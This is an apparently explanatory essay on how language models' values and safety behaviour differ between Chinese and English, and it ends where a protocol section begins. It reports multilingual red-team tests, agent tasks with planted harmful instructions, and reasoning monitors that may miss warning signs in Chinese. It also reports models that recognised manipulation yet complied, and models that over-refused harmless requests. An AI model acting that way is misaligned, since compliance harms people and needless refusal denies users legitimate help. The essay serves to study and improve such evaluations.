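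We could assess all four explanations more easily if we knew whether a model uses the same internal computations in both languages. A model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of layers. Interpretability researchers study these numbers to find out what they represent.

In 2024, Chris Wendler and colleagues examined Llama 2's internal activations while it worked in languages other than English. The activations in the middle layers often corresponded to the English word for the answer before later layers produced the word in the right language. Waight and colleagues cite this work as evidence that English serves as an internal pivot. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the opposite of small is" in English, French and Chinese. They found internal features for smallness and for opposites that were shared across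 the languages, and separate features that selected the output language.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) supports this division with an experiment that added a pattern of numbers representing "antonym" to the internal state of Llama 3.1 70B. The pattern made the model more likely to give an antonym, but the rest of the prompt determined whether the answer was in Spanish or English. The pattern therefore seems to represent opposites in general rather than English ones. Separate models trained on English, Chinese and French also represent the same story in similar ways, according to *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025), and patterns that predict brain activity in listeners of one language also predict it in listeners of another.

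Shared concepts are not necessarily neutral, however. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight languages, including Chinese. They measured where 1,000 English concepts lay between pairs of opposites. For instance, a wedding dress might lie nearer to white or to red. Before measuring, they aligned each pair of models on 3,000 other common words, because two models can represent the same meanings with different numbers.

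Learning a second language changed a model's English concepts by more than two English-only models usually differ. The differences were largest in the middle layers, where concepts seem to be most widely shared. One comparison gave the bilingual and English-only models the same amount of English, so the bilingual model had twice as much training overall. The other gave them the same total training, so the bilingual model had half as much English. The effect appeared in both comparisons, so it is unlikely that either imbalance alone explains it.

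If this also happens in large models, Chinese text may change a model's English answers as well as its Chinese ones. Comparing answers across prompt languages would miss that part of the influence. But Mukherjee and colleagues studied models with only 310 million parameters, and they measured the positions of concepts rather than answers to questions.

### Value directions in C-Voices

In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for shared representations of values. Their C-Voices dataset has 14,400 dilemmas in each of six languages. DeepSeek wrote the dilemmas in Chinese, using topics from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. Each dilemma is a choice between an action that upholds one of twelve official Chinese values and an action that does not.

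The researchers recorded the internal states of four open models as they processed the two kinds of action. For each value and each layer they took the average state for the supporting actions, μ⁺, and for the conflicting ones, μ⁻, and calculated

v = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖.

This *value direction* points from the conflicting actions towards the supporting ones. Adding a multiple of it to the model's internal state while the model answered made the model agree more with the supporting actions. Directions from the Chinese dilemmas also worked in the five other languages, so the models must represent something relevant in a similar way in all of them.

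The direction could represent "the more decent option", which most people would recognise in any language, rather than something especially Chinese. The twelve values include justice, integrity and friendliness, and the conflicting action usually favours personal or short-term gain.

Without any steering, the answers still varied with the language. Mistral-7B scored 63.55 for agreement with the supporting actions in Chinese and 88.06 in English. That gap is easier to explain by a small model trained mainly on English struggling with Chinese than by a Chinese prompt bringing out Chinese values. Qwen3-8B scored 89.02 in Chinese and 93.69 in English. Yet when Qwen had to choose between the actions, its average probability of choosing the supporting one was almost identical, at 62.6 percent in Chinese and 62.7 percent in English.

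### How shared concepts can lead to different answers

The opposite of "small" is "big" in any language, so a model that uses the same concepts in both languages should give equivalent answers. But a seagull can be matched with a dog because both are animals, or with the sky because seagulls fly there, and there is no single correct answer. Both relations may be active in the model in either language, and its answer depends on how much weight each one gets.

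A simple model makes this concrete. Let P be the probability of choosing the sky, and suppose that

log(P / (1 − P)) = c + l,

where *c* comes from the shared concepts and *l* from everything the language adds, such as a guess about the user or associations from Chinese text. Say that *l* is 0 in English and 0.4 in Chinese. If the concepts alone give the sky a 45 percent chance, Chinese raises it to 55 percent, and at temperature 0 the answer flips. If the concepts alone give it a 5 percent chance, Chinese raises it only to about 7 percent, and the answer stays the same.

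The same small influence would therefore change many close judgments and few clear ones. It would also leave most of the model's internal activity alike in the two languages, so evidence of shared concepts cannot rule out a real language effect. Nor can it identify the cause, because training text, a clue about the user, later training and weaker Chinese could each contribute to *l*. They do make different predictions:

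| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and English training texts differ | Differences follow what the texts say, and remain when the prompt states the user's country | Training on state-scripted news made Llama 2 more favourable to China, most of all in Chinese | The experiment concerned political content, and no similar one has tested reasoning style |
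| The prompt language is a clue about the user | Stating the country removes most of the difference | Advice for users from China averaged 3.50 in both languages once the prompt stated the country | An American label hardly changed survey answers in Chinese |
| Later training was mainly in English, or imposed one manner | The gap between languages grows or shrinks during later training | Models from different countries give similar answers about values, and individualist advice to users in most countries | No direct comparison of the same model before and after later training |
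| The model is weaker in Chinese | More errors on questions without cultural content, and smaller differences in better models | Lower ability on general questions in Chinese, and a very low Chinese score for Mistral-7B on C-Voices | The political difference was larger in more capable models, and GPT-4o's word grouping moved away from chance in Chinese |

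## Can a model be said to have consistent values if its answers change with language?

It can, depending on what "consistent" means. Two judges can apply the same law and care about the same things, yet one convicts more often. A model that blames people more in English than in Chinese could be like those judges, or it could be following different principles in each language. "Consistent values" can mean at least four things.

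### Four claims about consistency

| Claim | What it requires of the model | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdicts | It judges the same case the same way in every language | Verdicts that differ more between languages than between repeated runs and rewordings in one language |
| Same priorities | It puts the same considerations first when they conflict | Loyalty reliably outweighs honesty in Chinese but not in English, after allowing for overall severity |
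| Same reasons accepted when challenged | It responds to the same argument in the same way in every language | It still defends one verdict in Chinese and another in English after seeing the arguments for both |
| Same firm limits | It refuses a short list of requests in every language | It reliably refuses one request on the list in English and reliably carries it out in Chinese |

Current models do not give the same verdicts in every language, but their priorities may still be stable. Li and colleagues found roughly this pattern in their dilemmas, where the severity of the models' verdicts changed more across languages than their priorities did.

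Researchers can test a model's priorities directly by making it choose between two values. Anthropic has written scenarios that do this to compare different companies' models. In the scenarios where the models disagreed most, Claude models favoured "ethical responsibility" and "intellectual integrity and objectivity" more than the others did. Giving one model the same scenarios in Chinese and English would show whether its ranking of values changes with the language.

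The claim about reasons has the least evidence. It could be tested by collecting cases in which the verdict flipped, showing the model its own Chinese and English arguments together, and asking for a new verdict in each language. If the new verdicts matched in 90 cases out of 100, most of the original differences would look like oversights, since verdicts chosen by coin toss would match in about 50. Models also tend to change their answers when a user disagrees, so the test should include some bad arguments. If the model accepted those just as readily, its new verdicts would show only a tendency to agree with whatever it is shown.

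Showing that a model has a firm limit takes different evidence from showing what it prioritizes, which requires many cases. A firm limit is supposed to hold in every case, so one reliable exception refutes the claim that the model has it. A model could give different answers about family quarrels whenever the language changes and still refuse in every language to help make a biological weapon.

### What developers aim for

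Anthropic and OpenAI have both published statements of how their models should behave, and both statements leave room for answers to vary. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic aims for "good judgment and sound values that can be applied contextually". Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) says the constitution does not specify how those values should vary between languages. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI asked for consistent standards across similar situations but allowed responses to differ when relevant context, such as cultural norms or local law, justified it.

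These aims are closer to requiring the same priorities than the same verdicts. Neither settles whether the language of a message is itself relevant context. For example, if two people describe the same quarrel, one in Chinese and one in English, it is unclear whether their situations count as similar.

### What Claude expresses in 20 languages

Anthropic's study, published in July 2026, examined real conversations instead of test questions. The researchers sampled 309,815 anonymised conversations in which the user had given Claude a subjective task. They drew equally on three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, which gave about 5,000 conversations for each pair of model and language. A Claude model then marked each of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, as present or absent in each conversation. The researchers looked for values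 that tended to appear together and summarised them on four axes:

- Deference or caution: accommodating what the user wants, or guarding against risk and harm.
- Warmth or rigor: being positive and caring, or being accurate and precise.
- Depth or brevity: explaining at length, or doing only what the user asked.
- Candor or execution: admitting uncertainty, or producing a polished and confident answer.

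Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigor in English and Russian. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Anthropic lists Chinese among the languages in which Claude emphasises different values than in English, but doesn't name it as an extreme on any axis. Since English is at the cautious end of the deference-caution axis and near the rigorous end of the warmth-rigor axis, Claude's Chinese answers must be somewhat more deferential and warmer than its English ones. That does not make them more holistic or interdependent, because Claude can warmly advise a user to put herself first.

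The researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. If Arabic speakers ask for more personal advice, for example, that alone should not make Claude look warmer in Arabic. But the users chose their own languages, and nobody sent Claude the same message in all 20 languages. Users of different languages may differ in age, profession or tone in ways the controls miss.

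The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* (2026) reports that the four axes capture 15 percent of the variation in expressed values that remains after the controls. This figure measures how much of the difference between conversations the axes can summarise, not how much of it language explains.

The published figures for the three models give an idea of how small such effects can be. On the axis from deference to caution, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were on average 0.14 and 0.09 standard deviations towards deference, and Opus 4.7 was 0.24 towards caution. The share of variation on that axis that depends on the model is the average of the squares:

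(0.14² + 0.09² + 0.24²) / 3 ≈ 0.03.

The choice of model accounts for about 3 percent. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than a random one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61 percent of the time. A single user would hardly notice this difference, but it could matter across millions of conversations.

The study's main weakness is that Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, also did the labelling. If it labels ordinary Hindi politeness as warmth, the study will overstate how warm Claude's Hindi answers seem to Hindi speakers. The Decoder reports that Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out remaining bias. Labels from native speakers would be a better check.

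Anthropic suggests that two people who ask Claude about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might get different impressions of its quality. If Claude mentions the same faults in both languages but more gently in Hindi, only its manner has changed. Its priorities have changed if it leaves out some of the faults in Hindi, because it is then putting kindness ahead of honesty. Measuring the average warmth of its answers can't distinguish these two cases.

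The Decoder adds that Anthropic does not attribute values to Claude as an agent and describes only patterns in its responses. Those patterns are enough to assess all four claims about consistency, because each claim is about how a model answers.

### Personality tests

A 2026 study in *Royal Society Open Science* compared chatbots' personality scores in English and Chinese. Researchers at China's University of Science and Technology gave five chatbots a standard 60-item questionnaire in both languages, 30 times each, according to PCWPlus' Hungarian news report *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*. The questionnaire measures the "Big Five" traits, including openness, which means curiosity, imagination and an interest in art and ideas.

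| Openness, from 1 to 5 | English | Chinese | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 4.74 | 4.03 | −0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.38 | 4.81 | +0.43 |

Twelve of the 60 statements concern openness, so ChatGPT's fall is equivalent to lowering eight or nine of those answers by one point. ChatGPT's self-rated openness was higher than DeepSeek's in English but lower in Chinese. A company that chose between them using an English personality test could therefore get the opposite of what it wanted for its Chinese customers.

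These scores are weak evidence about values. An incurious person can be honest and fair, so a lower openness score does not refute any of the four claims. It is also unclear what the scores measure in a chatbot. Zierahn (2026), in *A Psychometric Critique of Big Five Testing in Large Language Models*, notes that psychologists developed and validated these questionnaires for people. The chatbots in the Chinese study generally described themselves as cooperative, reliable and emotionally stable, perhaps partly because developers train them to present themselves that way. The results do count against the idea that a Chinese prompt pushes every model towards one "Chinese personality". The scores also did not match those of people in the developers' own countries.

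### Which answers change?

A model might have the same values in every language on some subjects and different ones on others. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) found this pattern in eight European languages but did not test Chinese. The study used 24 questions from the European Values Study, a survey that human translators had already translated into each language.

Labat and colleagues began with more than thirty open-weight models, but only seven answered consistently enough for the full test, and even their answers varied considerably. Each model answered each question 720 times in every language, once for each combination of the 120 possible orders of the five answers, two ways of labelling them and three ways of ending the prompt. The researchers took the most probable answer each time, so none of the variation came from random sampling.

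To measure the effect of language, they calculated how much knowing the language reduces uncertainty about the answer. For an answer R and a language L, this is

I(R; L) = H(R) − H(R | L),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If a model always agreed with a statement in four languages and always disagreed in the other four, its overall uncertainty would be 1 bit, knowing the language would remove all of it, and the result would be 1. If the model agreed half the time in every language, knowing the language would not help, and the result would be 0.

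The table gives the average for the seven models, with agreement and strong agreement counted together. The last column gives the most common answer from Qwen2.5-72B, one of the steadiest models, in the eight languages.

| Subject of the statement | Effect of language, in bits | Qwen2.5-72B: agree / neutral / disagree |
|---|---|---|
| People need a job to develop their talents | 0.56 | 3 / 4 / 1 |
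| Children have a duty to care for ailing parents | 0.43 | 5 / 2 / 1 |
| Work comes before leisure | 0.39 | 0 / 3 / 5 |
| Having children is a duty to society | 0.38 | 1 / 0 / 7 |
| Same-sex couples are equally good parents | 0.15 | 8 / 0 / 0 |
| Taxes should go towards preventing pollution | 0.14 | 8 / 0 / 0 |
| Employers should favour men over women | 0.12 | 0 / 0 / 8 |

The models' answers varied most with language on questions about work and family duty, and least on questions about discrimination and the environment. Labat and colleagues suggest that developers' training against harmful answers may have fixed the models' positions on those last two topics but not on the other topics. They also consider a second explanation, that the models connect the languages imperfectly.

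Language mattered more on some subjects partly because the models' answers there were less certain, and language can't have much effect on an answer that never changes. But the answers were just as uncertain on whether people exaggerate global warming as on whether work comes before leisure (1.34 bits in both cases), and language had only about half as much effect on the climate question (0.20 against 0.39). Something more specific must connect language with attitudes to work and family.

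The order of the options also mattered about as much as the language. For Llama 3.1 70B, the steadiest model, order accounted for 0.21 bits on average and language for 0.19. This does not undermine the comparison between languages, since every language had the same 120 orders, but it does show that even the steadier models' answers to many questions were unstable.

Newer models show a similar division. *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compared answers in four languages from two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini) and two Claude models (Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6). The models rated sensitive topics from 0 to 100, with 20 runs for each score. Ratings of gender equality, democracy and free speech were fairly stable across languages. In Arabic, the models generally gave lower scores to homosexuality,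 premarital sex and abortion, and higher scores to Islam, Christianity and religion in general.

The wording of the question could explain some of these shifts. Models had to rate "how important and positive" each topic is for society, and religion can be important without being positive. The question also did not specify which society. If a model interprets the Arabic word for "society" as an Arab society, its answer may reflect a factual judgment about a different place rather than a change in values.

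GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 rated homosexuality relatively highly in Chinese, even though surveys in mainland China find fairly low acceptance of it. The post warns against treating the results as proof of a "coherent language-specific latent value system", and the Chinese scores support that caution. Sonnet 4.6's results were odder still, since it refused all 20 times in Hindi but gave almost every topic a score between 60 and 70 in the other languages.

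### The case for giving everyone the same answer

Equal treatment is a good reason to want the same verdict in every language. Suppose two colleagues both reported a third for padding his expenses, and each asks a model whether this was wrong. The answer in Chinese is that the report was fair, but the answer in English is that it was disloyal. The two colleagues did the same thing to the same person, so nothing in their conduct justifies the difference.

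A user who reads only one language can't see when a model answers differently in another. Someone who asks a Chinese friend and an American friend for advice knows that their backgrounds may affect their answers and can allow for it, but a model answers under the same name in Chinese and English. A bilingual user could ask in both and keep the more flattering reply.

Requiring a model to give the same answer in every language doesn't settle which answer it should give. If its verdict on an act is "wrong" in English and "excusable" in Chinese, changing either verdict to match the other would make the model consistent. A developer that tests mostly in English will probably treat the Chinese verdict as the mistake.

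### The case for adapting

The problem is worse because the English answers aren't neutral. *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet's answers to 55 World Values Survey questions with data from 90 countries, using both the survey questions and requests for advice. The answers were closest to those of Northern European and English-speaking countries. The Argument, an online magazine, found that models tend to express liberal and secular values even in languages whose typical speakers do not share them. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that American values persist in Chinese models too, so using a Chinese company's model does not avoid the problem.

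Norms also differ for good reasons. How much adult children owe their parents may depend on whether the state provides pensions and nursing homes, and on what the parents gave up because they expected help later. Giving the same answer regardless of these circumstances is consistent but less accurate.

No simple correction would remove the bias. In Jeripity Venkata's study of personal advice, the models were most individualist, compared with people in the users' countries, on gender and marriage, but they were less individualist than those people on workplace authority. Telling the models to be "more collectivist" for Chinese users might improve their advice about marriage but worsen their advice about bosses.

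Matching the local majority also has a drawback. People often ask for advice because they disagree with those around them. The Argument gives the example of a survey statement that people who dress, act or identify as the opposite sex should be treated like anyone else. Models that answer usually agree strongly, while only 12 percent of people in the World Values Survey do. If a model adapted to that majority, a transgender user would get less supportive advice in the places where support is hardest to find.

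### A slogan and a sick father

The two positions conflict less over an advertising slogan than over a moral verdict. In the slogan experiment, GPT tended to recommend the family-oriented slogan in Chinese and the individual-oriented one in English. If it inferred the likely customers from the prompt's language, it could have applied the same standard of which slogan would sell better to two different markets. Its priorities would then be consistent even though its recommendations differed.

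The model's guess that the customers are in China can still be wrong. Dataconomy reports that the researchers advise companies to choose a prompt language that suits the audience's culture. That may improve the slogans, but it leaves the user to correct for an assumption the model never mentioned. It would be better for the model to state the assumption or ask where the customers are. Adapting is reasonable here as long as the user can see it.

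A moral verdict is a harder case. Suppose a woman decides not to move back to her home town to care for her father after his stroke, and asks a model whether she did something wrong. The model says no in English and yes in Chinese.

Letting down somebody who relied on you is worse than disappointing somebody who did not, and a model can apply that principle in every language. A defender of adaptation could say that the Chinese father probably expected his daughter to come home and planned his old age around it, while the American father probably did not. If so, the difference between the answers is defensible. But the language of the daughter's question is poor evidence of whether her own father relied on her, when the model could ask.

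Now suppose she explains that her father never expected her to come, has good care, and told her to keep her job. If the model still condemns her in Chinese and excuses her in English, different assumptions about her circumstances can't explain the difference, because she has described them. The model must be applying a different standard, or the same one more strictly. Treating her the same in both languages then seems more important. The model can tell her that many people in her community would disagree with her choice, which is useful information, without adopting their opinion.

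This suggests letting language affect a model's tone, examples and initial assumptions about the facts, but not how severely it judges once the facts are stated. Most dilemmas leave out some of the circumstances, so models have to fill them in. A better experiment would state the expectations of everyone involved. If the difference between languages then disappeared, the models had probably been assuming different circumstances in each language. If it remained, they had probably been applying different standards.

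### Whose values would a Chinese answer match?

Even someone who wants models to adapt to their users might object to using language as the guide. Chinese speakers live in mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere, under very different laws and family customs, and people within each place also disagree. English is an even worse guide, because many people use it as a second language, including in Nigeria and India. The title of *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) makes the related point that a model's fluency in a language is different from familiarity with a culture.

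The language a user writes in may be weak evidence of what they believe. Suppose 70 percent of a model's Chinese-speaking users believe that children must care for ailing parents, compared with 50 percent of its English-speaking users. A model that assumes everyone writing in Chinese holds this belief will be wrong about 30 percent of them. In English, any guess would be wrong about half the time. Asking the user would be more accurate in both languages.

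A stated country is a better clue, because it at least identifies the laws and institutions that apply. In Jeripity Venkata's study, GPT-5.4 was the only one of the three models that responded to the stated country but not to the language, which is close to how a model should behave if this objection is right. But people in the same country also disagree, so a model can't infer that a Chinese user agrees with her neighbours just because she mentions where she lives.

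Anthropic writes that deciding how Claude's values should vary would require weighing the views of the people who speak each language. Surveying those views would help a developer choose a default manner, such as how directly to criticise a business plan. It would help less with the woman with the sick father, because the verdict is about her, and she might not want stricter answers about family duty even if most Chinese speakers did.

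## What should safety tests in several languages measure?

Safety tests in several languages should measure how often a model gives unsafe answers overall and whether it answers the same requests safely in each language. A model can give unsafe answers equally often in Chinese and English, but to different requests. Tests also need to separate the effect of language from variation between runs, translation mistakes, and graders that are stricter in one language.

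Most safety research is in English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that researchers studied English about ten times as often as Chinese. About half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) criticises the review for not following a formal method, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a count in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English.

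A developer that tests a model in English and releases it to Chinese speakers is assuming that a model that is safe in English is also safe in Chinese. *All Languages Matter* (2023) found that English safety training carried over only partly to other languages. The models it tested are long out of date, but developers still need to check this assumption for each new model.

### Which language effects matter for safety?

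Most of the findings on reasoning style have no bearing on safety. Pairing the seagull with the sky in Chinese and with the dog in English does not make a model more dangerous in either language. Neither does drawing more objects in a landscape or rating itself as less open to new ideas.

Shifts in moral judgment are more relevant to safety. Li and colleagues found that models blamed people less when told to reason in Chinese. If a model also took a more lenient view of harmful requests in Chinese, it might help with something that it would refuse in English. But a model could be lenient when judging a family quarrel and still refuse to help with a crime. Researchers could check by asking several models to judge quarrels and respond to harmful requests in both languages. If the models that became most lenient about quarrels in Chinese also complied with harmful requests more often in Chinese,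 the shift in moral judgment would be a useful warning sign.

Attribution might matter when a request is ambiguous. Someone who asks how to open a locked car may be its owner or a thief. A model that gives more weight to circumstances in Chinese might be more likely to respond as if the user had lost the keys. But the evidence for that shift in newer models is weak, and nobody seems to have tested whether it affects refusals.

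As with other close judgments, any such effect should be largest for borderline requests, so a test of only clearly harmful requests could miss it.

### What do institutes and developers test now?

The broadest public tests come from a network of government AI institutes. The network's first multilingual exercise aimed to find out whether and how results change with the language of the test, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report the findings in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages, including English, Mandarin and Cantonese. The full set had 699 requests, covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to manipulate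 the model.

Human graders found an average of 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Both models did slightly better in English than in most other languages, including Mandarin, and every language was within about 10 to 15 percent of English. On the manipulation attempts, the two models gave acceptable answers in Mandarin 65 and 67 percent of the time. On privacy, however, the best of the other languages beat English by about 8 percent for one model and 14 percent for the other.

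These figures are a rough guide because both models are now old and the results come from a single run per language. It is also unclear whose standards the graders applied, since Australia's institute graded the Mandarin answers and no institute from mainland China took part. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) calls the methods rigorous but notes that Singapore ran the models and built the tools that applied the harm categories.

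A later exercise tested agents, which are models that can use tools such as email and file search. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages, all involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent passed, calculated from the published percentages and numbers of tasks.

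| Type of task | Tasks | Model A, English | Model A, Chinese | Model B, English | Model B, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for something harmful | 93 | 49% | 31% | 33% | 26% |
| The user's request is harmless, but material that the agent reads contains a harmful instruction | 38 | 66% | 39% | 11% | 16% |
| The request is harmless, but a careless agent could leak information | 25 | 72% | 68% | 12% | 48% |
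| All tasks | 156 | 57% | 39% | 24% | 27% |

Model A was clearly less safe in Chinese by this measure. Model B seems slightly safer in Chinese, but only because of the last type of task, where most of its English failures were technical. Graders failed it for stopping partway or not managing to use its tools. Without those 25 tasks, Model B passed 27 percent in English and 23 percent in Chinese. A safety test should therefore count unsafe actions separately from breakdowns. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) similarly argues that chatbot tests can fail to separate unsafe answers from poor grammar. It adds that a yes-or-no measure of refusal misses answers that go along with a user's dangerous assumption.

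Developers publish less detail by language. Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its new models, first compared accuracy in English with accuracy in several low-resource languages for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The card for Claude Opus 5 lists multilingual tests among its capability evaluations. These tests measure ability rather than safety, but Anthropic did test Claude Mythos Preview on harmful requests in seven languages, including English and Mandarin. The model's answers were harmless 97.84 percent of the time, with minimal differences between languages. That average is reassuring, but the model may have failed on different requests in different languages.

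### Language or setting?

A request in Chinese may also be about a Chinese place, law or institution, so a test can confuse the effect of the language with that of the setting. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) separated the two for English and Korean. They wrote 670 harmful requests in four versions each, pairing either language with either an American or a Korean setting, and another 565 in both languages with no particular setting. They gave the requests to 14 models and scored the harm in each answer from 0 to 100.

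Harm scores were about 10 points lower in Korean than in English, and about 4 points lower when the setting was Korean. The models therefore looked safer in Korean, contrary to the usual concern that models are less safe in languages other than English. However, the requests included manipulative wording that red-teamers had refined on mostly American models, and Lee and colleagues suggest that translation may have made it less effective.

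They checked this by rewriting each request as one or two plain sentences asking for the same thing. The average gap between languages shrank to 0.9 points, but it was this small largely because the models differed in opposite directions. The five closed models still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points, while the five open ones complied more often, by 6.0 points. Some models also refused up to about twice as many harmless requests in Korean, so part of the apparent safety was overcaution. A test that counts only unsafe answers would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything in Chinese.

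### How can the measurement create a difference?

Translating a request can change its meaning. In the institutes' first exercise, the English version of one prompt was a request to "forge" someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used a more neutral word for "copy". The model's answers may have differed because the requests did. Changing the country can also change whether a request is harmful. One prompt was a request for help violating the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had already expired in Canada, where the Cantonese graders worked.

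Large safety tests also rely on AI graders. In the first exercise, the AI grader disagreed with people on 10.6 percent of the Mandarin answers and 18.9 percent of the Japanese ones. It erred most often on answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful help.

Suppose a share *u* of a model's answers is unsafe, and the grader misses a share *m* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the safe ones. The measured rate is then

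u(1 − m) + (1 − u)f.

Suppose 10 percent of a model's answers are unsafe in both English and Chinese, and the grader wrongly flags 2 percent of the safe ones in each language. If the grader misses 10 percent of the unsafe answers in English and 40 percent in Chinese, the measured unsafe rates will be 10.8 percent in English and 7.8 percent in Chinese. The grader's errors alone would make the model look three percentage points safer in Chinese.

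In the exercise with agents, AI graders were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Mandarin. The better of the two AI graders disagreed with people on 12 percent of the fraud tasks in English and 34 percent in Chinese. On the leakage tasks, it disagreed with them on 20 percent in English and 52 percent in Chinese. The Chinese figures probably overstate the disagreement, because they seem to include cases that the human graders could not rate.

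Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, tested whether ten recent models could judge if answers to questions about politics, religion, gender and other public issues expressed appropriate values. Native speakers had already labelled 4,750 such answers in 14 languages. The models graded them once with only a definition of appropriate values and once with a detailed checklist.

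| Grader | English, definition | Chinese, definition | English, checklist | Chinese, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 66.2% | 56.7% | 72.0% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.4% | 65.9% | 80.5% | 82.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.1% | 77.5% | 83.9% | 82.4% |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus | 63.4% | 72.9% | 72.9% | 82.0% |
| Average of all ten | 69.2% | 69.3% | 77.6% | 81.6% |

GPT-5.2 was 9 points less accurate in Chinese with the definition and 7 points more accurate with the checklist. The checklist also made it far stricter. Across all languages, it passed 92 percent of the appropriate answers with the definition but only 37 percent with the checklist. It is therefore not enough to check a grader once in English, or to check it in Chinese with instructions that differ from those in the real test.

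The Chinese and English answers were to different questions, so the table does not show that grading is easier in either language. If one set contained more inappropriate answers, a stricter grader would gain more accuracy on that set. A fairer comparison would give the grader the same answers in both languages.

Combining several graders does not remove the problem. Lee and colleagues compared 2,024 panels of three AI graders with human labels, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed harm and false alarms. The panel that did best on the original English requests scored 0.88 on them, but only 0.75 on the Korean versions set in Korea. The researchers chose a panel that was slightly worse in English but scored at least 0.78 on every version.

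**Written reasoning.** Developers also use monitors, often other AI models, to check a model's reasoning for signs of trouble that its answer may not show. Lee and colleagues examined cases in which a model was safe on one version of a request and unsafe on another. In about a third of the cases with visible reasoning, the model's reasoning identified the manipulation, but the model complied anyway.

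A monitor that reads Chinese less well could miss such a sign. The exercise with agents gives some indirect evidence, since the AI graders read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions and disagreed with people more often in Chinese. But it did not test whether a monitor catches the same warning sign in both languages. The monitor may also have to read a different language from the one used in the request, since Model B often reasoned in English on Swahili tasks.

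### Equal rates, different failures

Suppose testers put 1,000 requests to a model in both English and Chinese. It gives 50 unsafe answers in each language, but only 10 requests get an unsafe answer in both.

| | Safe in Chinese | Unsafe in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 910 | 40 |
| Unsafe in English | 40 | 10 |

Suppose a model fails 50 of 1,000 safety prompts in English and 50 in Chinese, but only 10 of those prompts fail in both languages. The failure rate is 5 percent in each language, even though the outcomes differ on 80 prompts. A developer that tested only in English and fixed every failure it found would leave 40 of the 50 Chinese failures in place.

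Some of the 80 would differ even without a change of language. Suppose a second run of the English requests changes 30 outcomes, 15 in each direction. It would repeat 35 of the original 50 failures, while the Chinese run repeats only 10. Subtracting the 30 from the 80 leaves about 50 that are due to language.

To see why the subtraction works, let *p* be the chance that one request gets an unsafe answer in English and *q* the chance that it gets one in Chinese. An English and a Chinese answer differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two English answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two Chinese answers with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of those last two from the first gives

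p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)².

Subtracting the rate at which repeated runs in one language differ from the rate at which answers in two languages differ gives zero only when a request is equally likely to get an unsafe answer in both languages. If a request gets an unsafe answer 20 percent of the time in English and 70 percent in Chinese, an English answer and a Chinese answer will differ in safety 62 percent of the time. Two answers in the same language will differ 37 percent of the time on average, and the remaining 25 percentage points are due to language.

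Testers also need to repeat the Chinese run, because the estimate of 50 assumes that a second Chinese run would change 30 outcomes too. If it changed 50, the average for the two languages would be 40, and only about 40 of the 80 differences would be due to language. Both estimates give only the number of affected requests, so testers need to run each request several times to find out which ones they are.

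The institutes found both balanced and one-sided changes. Canada's institute found that the models in the first exercise were about as likely to give an acceptable answer only in English as only in Cantonese, as in the example. Vij and colleagues report that over 80 percent of mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the answers, not from graders' opinions. But with only one run per language, some of those differences could be due to chance.

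In the exercise with agents, Korea's institute compared 239 pairs of English and Korean results. The agents passed in both languages in 62 pairs, failed in both in 118, passed only in English in 50, and passed only in Korean in 9. The outcome differed in 25 percent of pairs, and the pass rate was 17 points lower in Korean. Like the leniency in Li's dilemmas, the 50 to 9 split is too one-sided to be chance, but translation or stricter grading in Korean could explain it.

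### A protocol for Chinese and English

A test that could support or refute the inference would need these steps:

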